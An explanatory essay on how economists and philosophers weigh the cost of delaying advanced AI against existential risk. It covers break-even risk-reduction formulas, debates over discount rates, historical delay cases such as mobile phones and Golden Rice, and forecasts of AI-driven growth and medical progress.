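# The Cost of Delaying Beneficial AI: How Postponed Growth and Scientific Progress Are Weighed Against Existential Risk

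## How the cost of a delay is calculated

The cost of delaying beneficial AI is the value people lose because the benefits of advanced AI reach them later than they could have. Advanced AI here means systems that can do most of the intellectual work people now do, including scientific research. Economists and philosophers who expect such systems to speed up growth and medicine point out that, during a delay, people go without income they would have had, and some die of diseases that an earlier cure would have stopped. Many of the same writers think that advanced AI could also kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off, and that more years of safety work would make this less likely.

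Authors state the cost in dollars, in years of life, or as a share of the value of the whole future. Estimates of the share run from about a billionth per year to several percent. Much of that gap comes from differences in what authors count as a loss, how far ahead they look, and how much they discount later benefits.

The estimates can be compared by how much a one-year delay must reduce the chance of catastrophe to be justified. Suppose a developer can launch a powerful system today with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, or spend another year on safety and launch with a 9 percent chance. Under some assumptions, that one-percentage-point reduction is about ten million times larger than needed to justify the delay, while under others it is less than half of what is needed.

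### Expected value, and whose good counts

Nearly all the calculations use expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If there is a 90 percent chance of a future worth 100 units and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing, the expected value is 90 units. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point adds one unit, so a small reduction in risk is worth a great deal when the future would be very valuable.

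The catastrophes in question are existential ones. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as risks of irrevocably destroying humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The arithmetic below gives such an outcome a value of zero. Someone who thinks the worst outcomes are worse than extinction would need to use a negative number, which makes caution worth more.

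The value of the future depends on whose good counts. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible because billions of people lose the rest of their lives, but the absence of their descendants doesn't make it worse. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who might never exist also count, so extinction also destroys the value of every later generation.

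The loss from a delay also depends on which of the two views is used. About 60 million of the world's little over 8 billion people die each year, or roughly three quarters of one percent. On a person-affecting view, a year's delay means that this fraction of the people who count die before they can benefit from AI. On an impersonal view, new people replace those who die, so the loss that matters comes from the much smaller chance that humanity goes extinct before the benefits arrive.

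### The share of the future lost per year

The formula that follows is elementary bookkeeping and comes from no published model. Let W be the value, at the moment of arrival, of the future that advanced AI opens. If AI arrives today, people get W. If it arrives in a year, they get the value of one more year of life as it is now, which we can write as y, followed by a somewhat diminished W. Three rates do the diminishing:

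- δ, pure time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later;
- h, the yearly chance that the beneficiaries are gone before AI arrives;
- k, the yearly loss of attainable resources, for instance because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach.

Waiting a year therefore yields y + W(1 − δ)(1 − h)(1 − k). When the rates are small, the product of the three brackets is close to 1 − δ − h − k. Subtract the result from W, divide by W, and the share of the future's value that a year's delay costs is

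c ≈ δ + h + k − y/W

The cost c also includes a term that depends on whether a delay changes when humanity ends. If the end date is fixed, for example by the sun burning out, a year's delay means one less year at the new level, and c grows by the final year's share of W. If the end date moves back by a year too, that year isn't lost. With no discounting and no risk, c is then slightly negative, because people gain an extra year of ordinary life and lose none at the new level.

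Now bring in the danger. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if AI arrives today, and let a year's wait lower it by d. Launching now is worth (1 − p)W. Waiting is worth about (1 − p + d)(1 − c)W. The two are equal when d = c(1 − p)/(1 − c), and for small c this comes to

d ≈ c(1 − p)

This d is the break-even risk reduction. The factor 1 − p appears because a delay loses value only in the cases where AI would have gone well. The approximation is a little rough in how it treats y, because people enjoy the intervening year whether or not a catastrophe follows it. When y is a noticeable part of W, a more accurate version is d ≈ (δ + h + k)(1 − p) − y/W.

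Three examples, each with an initial 10 percent chance of catastrophe, show how widely the answers vary. The first applies a discount rate of 3 percent a year to W and leaves out everything else. The second has no discounting but assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year that some other disaster ends humanity before AI arrives. The third leaves out both and assumes that AI lifts humanity onto a plateau, a constant level of value that lasts until a fixed date a billion years away. In all three, the value of the year lived during the delay is too small to matter.

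| Assumption | Share of W lost per year | Break-even fall in a 10 percent risk | Longest wait worth making to remove the risk entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent discount rate | 3 percent | 2.7 percentage points | about 3.5 years |
| 0.1 percent yearly hazard | 0.1 percent | 0.09 percentage points | about 105 years |
| Billion-year plateau, no discounting | a billionth | about 0.00000009 percentage points | about 100 million years |

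The developer who could lower the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent should launch today under the first assumption and wait under the other two. Safety work may well find its easiest improvements first, so the developer should repeat the comparison each year and launch once another year of work would lower p by less than c(1 − p).

Suppose AI brings a constant value v per year forever, and a planner discounts it at rate r. The whole stream is worth v/r, and a year's delay loses a fraction r of it, which is v. The absolute loss from a year's delay is therefore one year at the new level, whatever the discount rate. The rate does change how much a catastrophe would destroy, so disagreements about the rate are mostly about the size of that loss. It is about 33 years of value at 3 percent, 1,000 years under a 0.1 percent hazard that continues after AI arrives, and a billion years on the undiscounted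 plateau.

### Discounting money and discounting welfare

The discount rates in government manuals mostly concern money, and a reader who carries them over to lives or happiness can go badly wrong. The standard formula descends from a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, and bears Ramsey's name:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η, the curvature of utility, measures how fast the welfare from an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At consumption C, an extra dollar adds welfare in proportion to C to the power −η, so if consumption grows at rate g, the welfare from that dollar shrinks by about ηg each year. Pure time preference reduces the dollar's value by a further δ a year. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much welfare from a dollar. Growth of 2 percent a year doubles consumption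 in about 35 years, so a dollar arriving then counts for half a dollar now, even with no pure time preference.

The ηg term applies to money. Ord gives two good reasons for discounting money: a person who receives a dollar early can invest it, and a person who receives it late is probably richer and needs it less. Neither reason applies to a stream of welfare, because the dollars have already been converted into welfare.

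British official discount rates for health show the difference. Until this year, the standard rate at HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, was 3.5 percent, the sum of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth (η at 1, g at 2 percent) and 1 percent for catastrophic risk. For health, the Treasury left out the growth term and used 1.5 percent. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study commissioned by the Treasury, the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend abolishing the separate health rate. They would convert health into money at a price that rises with incomes, then discount it at the same rate as everything else. If that price rises by 2 percent a year, the present value is practically the same as under the separate rate.

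The same equivalence applies to AI. Suppose AI, from the day it arrives, adds a fixed percentage to everyone's income. In dollars, that gain grows with the economy, so a year's delay reduces its present value by r − g rather than r. When η is 1, r − g equals δ, the same rate one gets by counting welfare directly. Applying a 3 percent discount rate for money to years of healthy life in effect assumes that a year of life is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.

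The choice of discount rate matters more when growth is very fast. If AI raises consumption growth to 10 percent a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 13 percent, using Freeman and Groom's recommended values of 1.25 for the curvature of utility and 0.5 percent for pure time preference. A dollar ten years away then counts for about 29 cents. Forecasting such growth but discounting the resulting dollars at 3 percent overstates what they add to welfare.

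### Discounting for the chance of extinction

A planner can also discount future welfare because people may not survive to enjoy it. The economist Nicholas Stern did so in *The Economics of Climate Change* (2007), a review for the British government. He rejected pure time preference but set δ at 0.1 percent a year to account for possible extinction, which implies about a 9.5 percent chance of extinction per century. In the cost-share formula, this rate belongs in h.

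Ord prefers to assign probabilities to whole futures rather than include risk in the discount rate, so that the hazard can vary over time and depend on present choices. This also helps avoid counting the danger from AI twice, since p already includes it. If a yearly extinction rate h is used, it should cover only background risk, the chance of catastrophe from causes other than the AI under discussion.

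The 1 percent catastrophe term in the British rate should not be read as an official estimate of existential risk. If all of it stood for extinction, humanity would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century. According to Freeman and Groom, the old guidance assumed that the term covered existential risk, individual mortality and the obsolescence of projects, in unspecified amounts. They keep the 1 percent but justify it as a premium, because public projects tend to pay off best when the economy is already doing well.

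### The dispute over pure time preference

The remaining term is δ. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments against earlier ones "ethically indefensible" and attributed the habit to a weak imagination. The fullest statement of this position is *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), by the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit. They consider several reasons for discounting, including uncertainty, the return on investment, the greater wealth of later generations and our special ties to people close to us. They argue that some of these are good reasons to discount, but none justifies discounting for time itself. For example, later benefits are often less certain, but then the planner should discount them according to how uncertain they are. Uncertainty often increases with distance in space too, but nobody proposes discounting harms at a fixed rate per mile.

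Cowen and Parfit's argument against discounting future well-being is forceful because discounts compound. They imagine a young person who must die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a trivial pleasure about two thousand years ago would outweigh hundreds of millions of equal pleasures today.

The main argument against a zero rate is that people are impatient. They save less than a perfectly patient person would, and they demand a return for waiting. On this view, a government that ignores their impatience replaces its citizens' preferences with those of philosophers. But impatience about one's own life may be weakness of will, and Shane Frederick's 2003 experiments, which Ord cites in support of a zero rate, found people roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits went to others. Decisions about AI affect other people,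 most of whom, on an impersonal view, live in the future, so Frederick's experiments seem more relevant than how people save for themselves.

In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans raised a more mathematical difficulty. Adding up welfare over an endless future without discounting gives an infinite total. A better policy may also give an infinite total, so the totals can't be used to rank the two. Koopmans showed that anyone who accepts a few natural-looking conditions on preferences over infinite futures must also accept some impatience. The result is sound, but it doesn't determine how much impatience, and a discount rate of a millionth of a percent would be enough. Ord avoids the problem by considering only futures of finite length, however long. He also notes that discounting does not always solve it, since value that grows faster than the discount rate still adds up to infinity.

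The two sides disagreed most directly about climate change. Stern combined the 0.1 percent extinction rate with an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent, for a discount rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus replied in *A Review of the Stern Review* (2007) that these values do not fit observed saving or returns. He preferred 1.5 percent for pure time preference and an η of 2, which at 2 percent growth give a discount rate of 5.5 percent. Damage of 1,000 dollars occurring 100 years from now is worth about 249 dollars today at Stern's rate and less than 5 dollars at Nordhaus's.

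Nordhaus also offered a thought experiment in which a flaw in the climate reduces consumption by 0.1 percent every year from 2200 onward. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth giving up more than half of one year's world consumption now to prevent that loss. Nordhaus took this result as a refutation of those assumptions. Stern's defenders answered that market returns reflect the choices living people make about their own money, and that future generations do not trade in those markets.

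Nordhaus is right that δ and η cannot be chosen separately if the aim is to match market returns. But whether to match them is an ethical question, and we can't settle it by observing the returns. With p at 10 percent, a pure time preference of 1.5 percent adds 1.35 percentage points to the break-even risk reduction for delaying AI, while Stern's 0.1 percent adds 0.09 points.

Impatience can sometimes strengthen the case for delay, however. One example takes a person-affecting view and assumes that AI would abolish a 1 percent yearly risk of death, and that a year of life now is as good as a year afterwards. Without discounting, the future is very long, so y/W is close to zero and the break-even reduction is about 0.9 points. With a 3 percent discount rate, the future after arrival is worth only 33 ordinary years, and the careful version of the formula gives 4 percent times 0.9, minus 3 percent,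 or 0.6 points. Discounting gives the near-term years at risk more weight relative to the long-term gains, so a smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify waiting. It likewise shifts the best launch dates in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people alive today.

### Rates that fall over time

Martin Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) argues that a planner who doesn't know the right discount rate should average the discounted values rather than the rates themselves. For example, if the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent, 1,000 dollars due in a hundred years is worth about 370 dollars today at the lower rate and about 8 at the higher one. The average is 189 dollars, which is equivalent to discounting at about 1.7 percent. Discounting at the average rate of 3 percent would give only 52 dollars.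 The equivalent rate is 2.8 percent over ten years and 1.2 percent over three hundred. It approaches the lower rate over long periods because the 5 percent case then adds almost nothing to the average.

Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present ones makes the equivalent discount rate rise with the time horizon. This was a puzzle because both methods look reasonable. Gollier and Weitzman resolved it in a 2010 paper by weighting each case by the value of an extra dollar in that case. With this correction, both methods give a rate that falls towards its lowest possible value as the horizon lengthens, provided the uncertainty persists.

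Freeman and Groom calibrated the standard model on British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth are too small and short-lived to lower the risk-free rate much. Only persistent uncertainty about which growth regime the economy will be in lowers it substantially, by about 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years.

Weitzman's reasoning also applies to delaying AI. Suppose AI brings a constant level of value forever, and discount rates of 3 percent and 0.1 percent get equal weight. The future is then worth about 33 years of that value at the higher rate and 1,000 years at the lower, or about 517 on average. A year's delay loses one year of that value at either rate, so the cost share is 1/517, or about 0.19 percent, rather than the 1.55 percent that comes from averaging the two rates. On this reckoning, someone who is unsure about discounting should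 behave almost like someone who is sure that the rate is low. The reasoning holds when the uncertainty is about growth or hazard. When it is about ethics, the reasoning also requires a common scale for comparing the value of the future under rival moral views, and philosophers dispute whether one exists.

### What experts recommend and governments use

Drupp, Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. The median recommended long-term discount rate was 2 percent, and 92 percent could accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. For the rate of pure time preference, δ, the mean answer was 1.1 percent, the median 0.5 percent and the most common answer zero. Many respondents recommended overall rates that differed from what their own parameter values imply under the Ramsey rule, which suggests that they treat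 the rule only as a guide. The agreement on 2 percent therefore applies to money in ordinary public projects, while respondents disagreed widely about δ, the part of the rate that carries over to welfare.

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, as in force in February 2026, set the British government's discount rate at 3.5 percent after inflation, falling to 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent after that. In September 2026 the Treasury announced a cut in the main rate to 3 percent, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and the chancellor confirmed it in the Budget, according to the University of York (2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and agreed to review the rate every five years.

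Freeman and Groom started with pure time preference of 0.5 percent, added 1.25 times growth of 1.5 percent, and subtracted 0.5 points for the chance of rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875 percent. They rounded this to 2 percent after comparing it with the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, their own survey and foreign practice, then added the 1 percent risk premium to reach 3 percent. Their rate falls to 2.5 percent after 30 years and 2.25 percent after 75. These are forward rates, meaning each applies only to the years in its own period, so a one-year delay takes 3 percent off the value of a benefit due in 20 years and 2.25 percent off one due in 100.

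For projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommend a starting discount rate of 1.5 percent, because help is worth most when society is poorest. A year of work that prevents an AI catastrophe is somewhat similar. If so, the benefits of waiting should be discounted at a lower rate than the benefits of arriving early, and a calculation that uses one rate for both is biased towards haste.

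In the United States, the discount rate depends on the purpose. In 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal regulation, revised its guidance for regulators and lowered the default discount rate to 2 percent. In January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* directed OMB to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version, under which agencies report results at both 3 and 7 percent. OMB rescinded the 2023 guidance the following month, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

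The 7 percent rate approximates the pre-tax return on private capital. Officials also use it to track costs under Executive Order 14192, which requires them to repeal ten rules for each new one. In an example from *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, published by OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations, an ongoing cost of 200 million dollars counts as 175 million if it begins in 2026 and 163 million if it begins in 2027. If the whole value of an AI future were discounted at 7 percent a year, a one-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut a 10 percent existential risk by at least 6.3 percentage points.

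Other official rates are much lower. OMB (2026) lists real rates from 1.1 percent for three-year projects to 2 percent for those of 20 years or more. These are forecasts of the interest the government will pay on its bonds. They are meant for lease-or-buy decisions and cost-effectiveness studies, and the memorandum expressly excludes their use for regulation and public investment.

None of these rates was designed for a technology that might transform the economy. Freeman and Groom advise against relying on a standard discount rate for large "transformational projects", which may alter the growth rate itself. They recommend calculating the effects on welfare directly. They recommend the same for anything more than 125 years away, and on an impersonal view nearly all of W lies that far in the future.

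## What a postponed year of growth and medical progress is worth

Economists can estimate the cost of a delay most directly after it ends, when they can see how much people value the product. For example, Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had mobile telephone technology ready by the early 1970s, but American service began only in 1983. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) spent the intervening years deciding who should run the networks.

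### Mobile telephones and consumer surplus

In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, the MIT economist Hausman (1997) measured the loss as consumer surplus, the difference between the most that customers would pay for something and what they do pay. Someone who would pay up to 100 dollars a month for a phone service and gets it for 49 has a surplus of 51 dollars a month, and loses all of it during a ban.

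Hausman inferred the most that people would pay from demand, because it can't be observed directly. He collected prices and subscriber numbers for the 30 largest American metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993 and adjusted for differences in income, population and commuting time. A 10 percent higher price went with about 5 percent fewer subscribers. He then extended the demand curve up to the price at which the last subscriber would give up the phone. If the curve is a straight line, the surplus is half the gap between that cut-off price and the actual price, times the number of subscribers. With an average bill of about 49 dollars a month, this came to 24 billion dollars a year. A curved demand line, on which a few customers would pay very high prices, gave 50 billion, with a standard error of 23 billion.

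Hausman thought 24 billion was too low because it seemed to imply that nobody would pay more than 97 dollars a month, while customers in some cities already paid up to 125. Using 125 dollars instead raised the lower estimate to 31 billion. That correction looks like a mistake, because the 24 billion figure results only if 97 dollars is the difference between the average bill and the most anyone would pay, which puts that maximum near 146 dollars. The original lower estimate is therefore safer.

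Hausman estimated the cost of the delay by asking what Americans would have gained in 1983 if they had already had mobile phones for ten years. With the demand and prices of 1994, they would have gained 50 billion dollars in that year alone. The gain would have been 33.5 billion if phones had cost 50 percent more, and 16.7 billion if demand had also been half as strong. He put the loss over the whole delay at around 100 billion.

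When the paper appeared, the economist Ariel Pakes objected that its method relies on demand at prices no customer had ever faced, where the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the demand curve. Pakes still found the lower estimate believable, since the business user who most wanted a mobile phone surely valued it at 100 dollars a month. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, pointed out that a handset cost 2,600 dollars in 1983 and 250 in 1991, so an earlier service would have been far more expensive than Hausman assumed. The FCC's plans of the mid-1970s would also have given each city one operator, instead of the two competing operators its later decision created.

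Rosston's point about handsets limits what anyone can claim about a delay, because the loss depends on why phones improve. If they improve because chips get cheaper every year, whether or not anyone sells phones, people lose only the first, expensive years of the service. But if companies learn to make better phones by selling them, a late start also pushes back every later improvement. The same question arises for AI, which improves partly through cheaper chips and partly through its own use in research.

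### Golden Rice

Delays in medicine or nutrition shorten lives, and the lost years must be given a monetary value before they can be compared with financial losses. Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene in its grains, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers had a prototype in 1999 and hoped to have commercial varieties by 2002, but a decade later no country had approved one.

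*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated what India lost in those ten years. Based on public-health figures and pessimistic assumptions, the rice would prevent about 204,000 disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to death or illness) annually. Wesseler and Zilberman valued each at 500 dollars, subtracted the cost of promoting and maintaining the rice, and discounted everything at 3 percent. A programme starting in 2002 was worth 2.76 billion dollars and one starting in 2012 was worth 2.06 billion, so the delay cost about 707 million dollars. India also lost 1.4 million life-years to the delay, or 2 million without discounting.

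Regulators can have good reason to wait if they expect to learn something, so Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how much irreversible harm the Indian government must have feared for waiting to make sense. They assumed a 50% chance that the fear would prove unfounded and an average wait of ten years to find out. Under these assumptions, approving the rice immediately is better unless the feared harm exceeds 1.7 billion dollars, about 85 times the cost of the programme. They modelled the government as if it were weighing costs and benefits, so the 1.7 billion reflects political resistance as much as any real belief about danger.

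The main criticism is that the rice was not ready in 2002, so regulators could not have been holding it back for the whole decade. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that experienced breeders had expected it to be ready by then, and that regulation slowed the breeding. Because each genetic insertion needed separate and costly approval, breeders worked on one at a time instead of testing several in parallel. This plausibly explains some of the delay, but it does not establish when the rice would have been ready under lighter rules. The estimate of about 200,000 life-years lost for each year that a working variety goes unused is therefore more reliable than the total for the decade. Critics also said that vitamin A can be supplied in other ways. Wesseler and Zilberman replied that these had been available for years, yet the deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan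 Africa.

The low price per life-year matters more than either objection. At 500 dollars each, 204,000 life-years are worth about 100 million dollars a year, a tiny fraction of what Americans lost by waiting for mobile phones. At 100,000 dollars each, a common benchmark in American health economics, they are worth 20 billion, nearly as much as Hausman's lower estimate for the phones. Any dollar total for a worldwide delay of AI also depends on the price chosen for a life-year, because many of the people who would gain most from better medicine have little money to pay for it.

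### How much growth AI would add

Economists have to forecast AI's benefits before they can estimate what a delay would lose, and past growth gives them reason to be cautious. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to maintain that pace.

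Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gets the best-known low estimate by multiplying a few shares together. Tasks that AI could affect make up about 20 percent of American work, weighted by pay. Firms would find it profitable to automate roughly a quarter of that work within ten years, or about 4.6 percent of all work. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by around 14 percent, productivity across the economy rises by 0.14 times 4.6 percent, or some 0.6 to 0.7 percent over the decade. Acemoglu then lowers the result because later tasks will be harder to automate. The final productivity gain is about 0.05 percent a year, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, with GDP up by 1.1 to 1.6 percent after ten years.

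The multiplication is sound, but Acemoglu took the share of exposed tasks from a 2023 study of the language models of that time, and current models can do much more. The method also leaves out new products and faster research. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with different readings of the evidence and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's.

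The Stanford economist Charles Jones accepts that AI will become extremely capable but expects its economic effects to start slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that production is a chain of tasks limited by its weakest link. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If it became free and unlimited, houses, meals and nursing would be as scarce as before.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for this. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by the factor

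(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily people can replace one task's output with another's. At zero they cannot replace it, and as σ approaches 1 the gain grows without limit. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, at which infinite software would add less than 1 percent to GDP. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, output would rise by about 19 percent. The same automation would raise output by 50 percent if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ were 0.75. The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining tasks, as displaced workers have usually done, those tasks would be less scarce and output would rise further.

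In Jones and Tonetti's full model, machines take over more tasks over time, including tasks in research, which then produces better machines. If machines improve relative to workers by 3.6 percent a year, as they have in American business as a whole, growth rises slowly and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above their old trend. If the whole economy instead automates as the computer industry has, at 9.5 percent a year, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers largely to the weight economists give to such bottlenecks.

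The highest estimates come from models in which some of the extra output AI produces is reinvested in AI. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes a simulation in which a planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary equipment, computer chips and AI research. More computing power automates more tasks and supplies more digital workers, which raises output, and the planner invests part of the increase in more computing power. On the default settings, the planner immediately puts a fifth of world output into AI, nearly 20 trillion dollars a year, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*. Growth reaches 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch's own *AI and explosive growth redux* calls extremely unlikely.

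The model has optional settings that slow the boom, such as investors who doubt that full automation is possible, or displaced workers who don't find new jobs. It assumes that AI can do physical work without waiting for robots, which makes the projected growth too fast. It also leaves out any effect of AI on research outside computing, which makes the growth too slow. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, called some of its cost assumptions controversial but valued it as "a starting point to argue about".

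| Estimate | Source of the growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Cheaper work on the few tasks worth automating within a decade | GDP 1.1 to 1.6 percent higher after ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Gradual automation of production and research | Growth of 2.5 percent a year by 2075 |
| RAND | Autonomous AI that replaces workers, assumed to be safe | On average 3.8 percentage points more growth a year than with AI that only assists people |
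| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | The same automation, much faster | Growth of nearly 10 percent a year by 2040 |
| Epoch AI, default settings | Output reinvested in chips and AI research | Growth of 23 percent in 2027 |

The fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model seems reasonable for software but doubtful for construction or nursing. An extra percentage point of growth is a moderate guess for the next ten years or so.

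### What people gain from AI already

So far, gains from AI have been measured mostly on single tasks. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found in a 2023 experiment that a chatbot helped people write professional documents faster and better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers. In both cases the less skilled or less experienced gained most. The effect is much harder to find in wider data. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots spread quickly but barely changed earnings or hours in the first years.

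One reason may be that firms must first reorganise their work, and national accounts miss much of that investment. Another, according to Ruan (2026) in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, is that the price of a digital service can fall close to zero while its benefit is immense. GDP counts what people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it directly.

Consumer surplus captures some of what GDP misses. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson reported in 2025 on an experiment that offered Americans money to give up generative AI for a month. Users wanted an average of 98 dollars a month, which comes to roughly 97 billion dollars for 2024 across about 82 million users. For comparison, NBER's *New Products and Price Indices* records Hausman's estimate that the internet was worth 6.8 billion dollars a year to consumers in 1997.

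The $97 billion figure is probably a poor estimate of what a year's delay would have cost. A student who gives up a chatbot while classmates keep theirs falls behind, so part of the $98 compensates for a disadvantage that wouldn't exist if nobody had the chatbot. On the other hand, the experiment leaves out gains to firms and any research that AI speeds up, which make up most of the benefit people expect from more advanced systems.

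### One extra point of growth, a year late

Suppose an economy produces 30 trillion dollars a year, roughly as much as the American one, and would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. If AI raises growth to 3 percent for ten years, after which growth returns to 2 percent, output ends up about 10 percent higher than it would have been.

If the ten fast years begin a year late, output for most of the decade is 1 percent lower than it would have been with an on-time start, a loss of a little over 300 billion dollars a year at first. In the eleventh year, the delayed economy is still growing at 3 percent while the on-time economy has slowed to 2 percent, so the delayed economy catches up and the two have equal output from then on.

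The gap never closes if the fast period ends on a fixed date. A country that adopts AI late might permanently lose an export industry to foreign rivals. It then gets nine years of fast growth instead of ten, and its output stays about 1 percent lower forever. The table gives the present value of the loss in each case, at the two discount rates that American regulators use.

| Effect of starting a year late | Loss at 3 percent | Loss at 7 percent |
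|---|---|---|
| The gap closes after eleven years | 3.0 trillion dollars | 2.4 trillion dollars |
| Output stays 1 percent lower forever | 33 trillion dollars | 6.3 trillion dollars |

If the delayed economy eventually catches up, the discount rate hardly matters, because the whole loss falls within eleven years. If the loss is permanent, the lower rate makes it five times as large. Two people can therefore agree on every forecast for the next ten years, but their estimates of the loss can still differ by a factor of eleven if only one of them expects the economy to catch up.

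If a delay affects the whole world and AI's boost to growth is temporary, it is more natural to assume that the gap closes, because the same inventions arrive a year later. But if AI raises the growth rate permanently, starting a year late leaves the world a year's extra growth behind at every later date, as in the second row. An economy that faces a 10 percent chance of losing everything gains about 3 trillion dollars of expected output by facing that danger a year later, which is as much as the closing gap costs.

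### The price of a longer life

These totals count better health only where it makes people produce more. Conversable Economist suggests that medical gains may matter more to human well-being than AI's effect on GDP, and the usual methods for valuing longer lives support this.

Economists start from the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. Estimates of this value come mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. An economist can value a single year by spreading the 10 million dollars over the years a typical person has left. With 40 years left and a 3 percent discount rate, each year is worth about 430,000 dollars.

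Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel extended the idea in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006). In their model, a year of life is worth what the person consumes in it, including leisure, plus the surplus enjoyment it brings. They found that longer lives since 1970 had added about 3.2 trillion dollars a year to American wealth, or about half of GDP. A permanent 1 percent fall in cancer deaths would be worth about 500 billion dollars. These figures grow with incomes because richer people value an extra year more.

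Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair applied a similar model to ageing in 2021. They valued a treatment that slows ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy at 38 trillion dollars, and one that adds ten years at 367 trillion. Curing a single disease is worth less, because the patient soon develops another. Slower ageing postpones many diseases at once, and people value extra years more if they expect to be healthy.

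A sum of 367 trillion dollars is more than ten years of American output, so nobody could pay it. It adds up what everyone alive, and people born later, would give up over their whole lives. Estimating the value of an extra decade of life from the small risks in wage data also requires a large extrapolation. The totals are more useful for comparing medical advances than as amounts of wealth.

Delaying such an advance by a year costs less than the advance's full value, because most people live long enough to get the treatment anyway. The main losers are those who die while waiting, since they can't catch up later as an economy can. About 3 million Americans die each year. If a set of treatments would have given each of them ten more healthy years, a one-year delay loses 30 million life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, that loss is worth $3 trillion, as much as the closing gap in the growth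 example. At $430,000, it is worth about $13 trillion.

### Decades of biology in a few years

People disagree about how soon AI could bring such treatments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known optimistic forecast in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects that, once AI systems surpass top scientists in most fields, they will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing with CRISPR, which often depended on a few talented people and which others could have made years earlier. Millions of AI researchers, he argues, would make more of these discoveries, and sooner. At that pace, a one-year delay would leave patients during those 5 to 10 years with medicine about ten ordinary years behind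 what they could have had.

The main objection, which applies Jones's weak-link argument to the laboratory, is that experiments take time however clever the scientist. Cells take time to divide, and researchers testing a drug against ageing must wait to see who falls ill. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test in people. If AI cuts the design time to nothing, the drug still takes six years, so the process is less than twice as fast.

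Amodei anticipates the objection, which is partly why he forecasts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and years of data to detect an effect. Trials of the first Covid vaccines gave clear results within months because the vaccines worked so well, but also because the virus was spreading fast and enough volunteers caught it. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, so even an excellent preventive drug would need years of testing. A blood test that predicts the disease could shorten the trials, but researchers would first have to show that changing the test result also changes the course of the disease.

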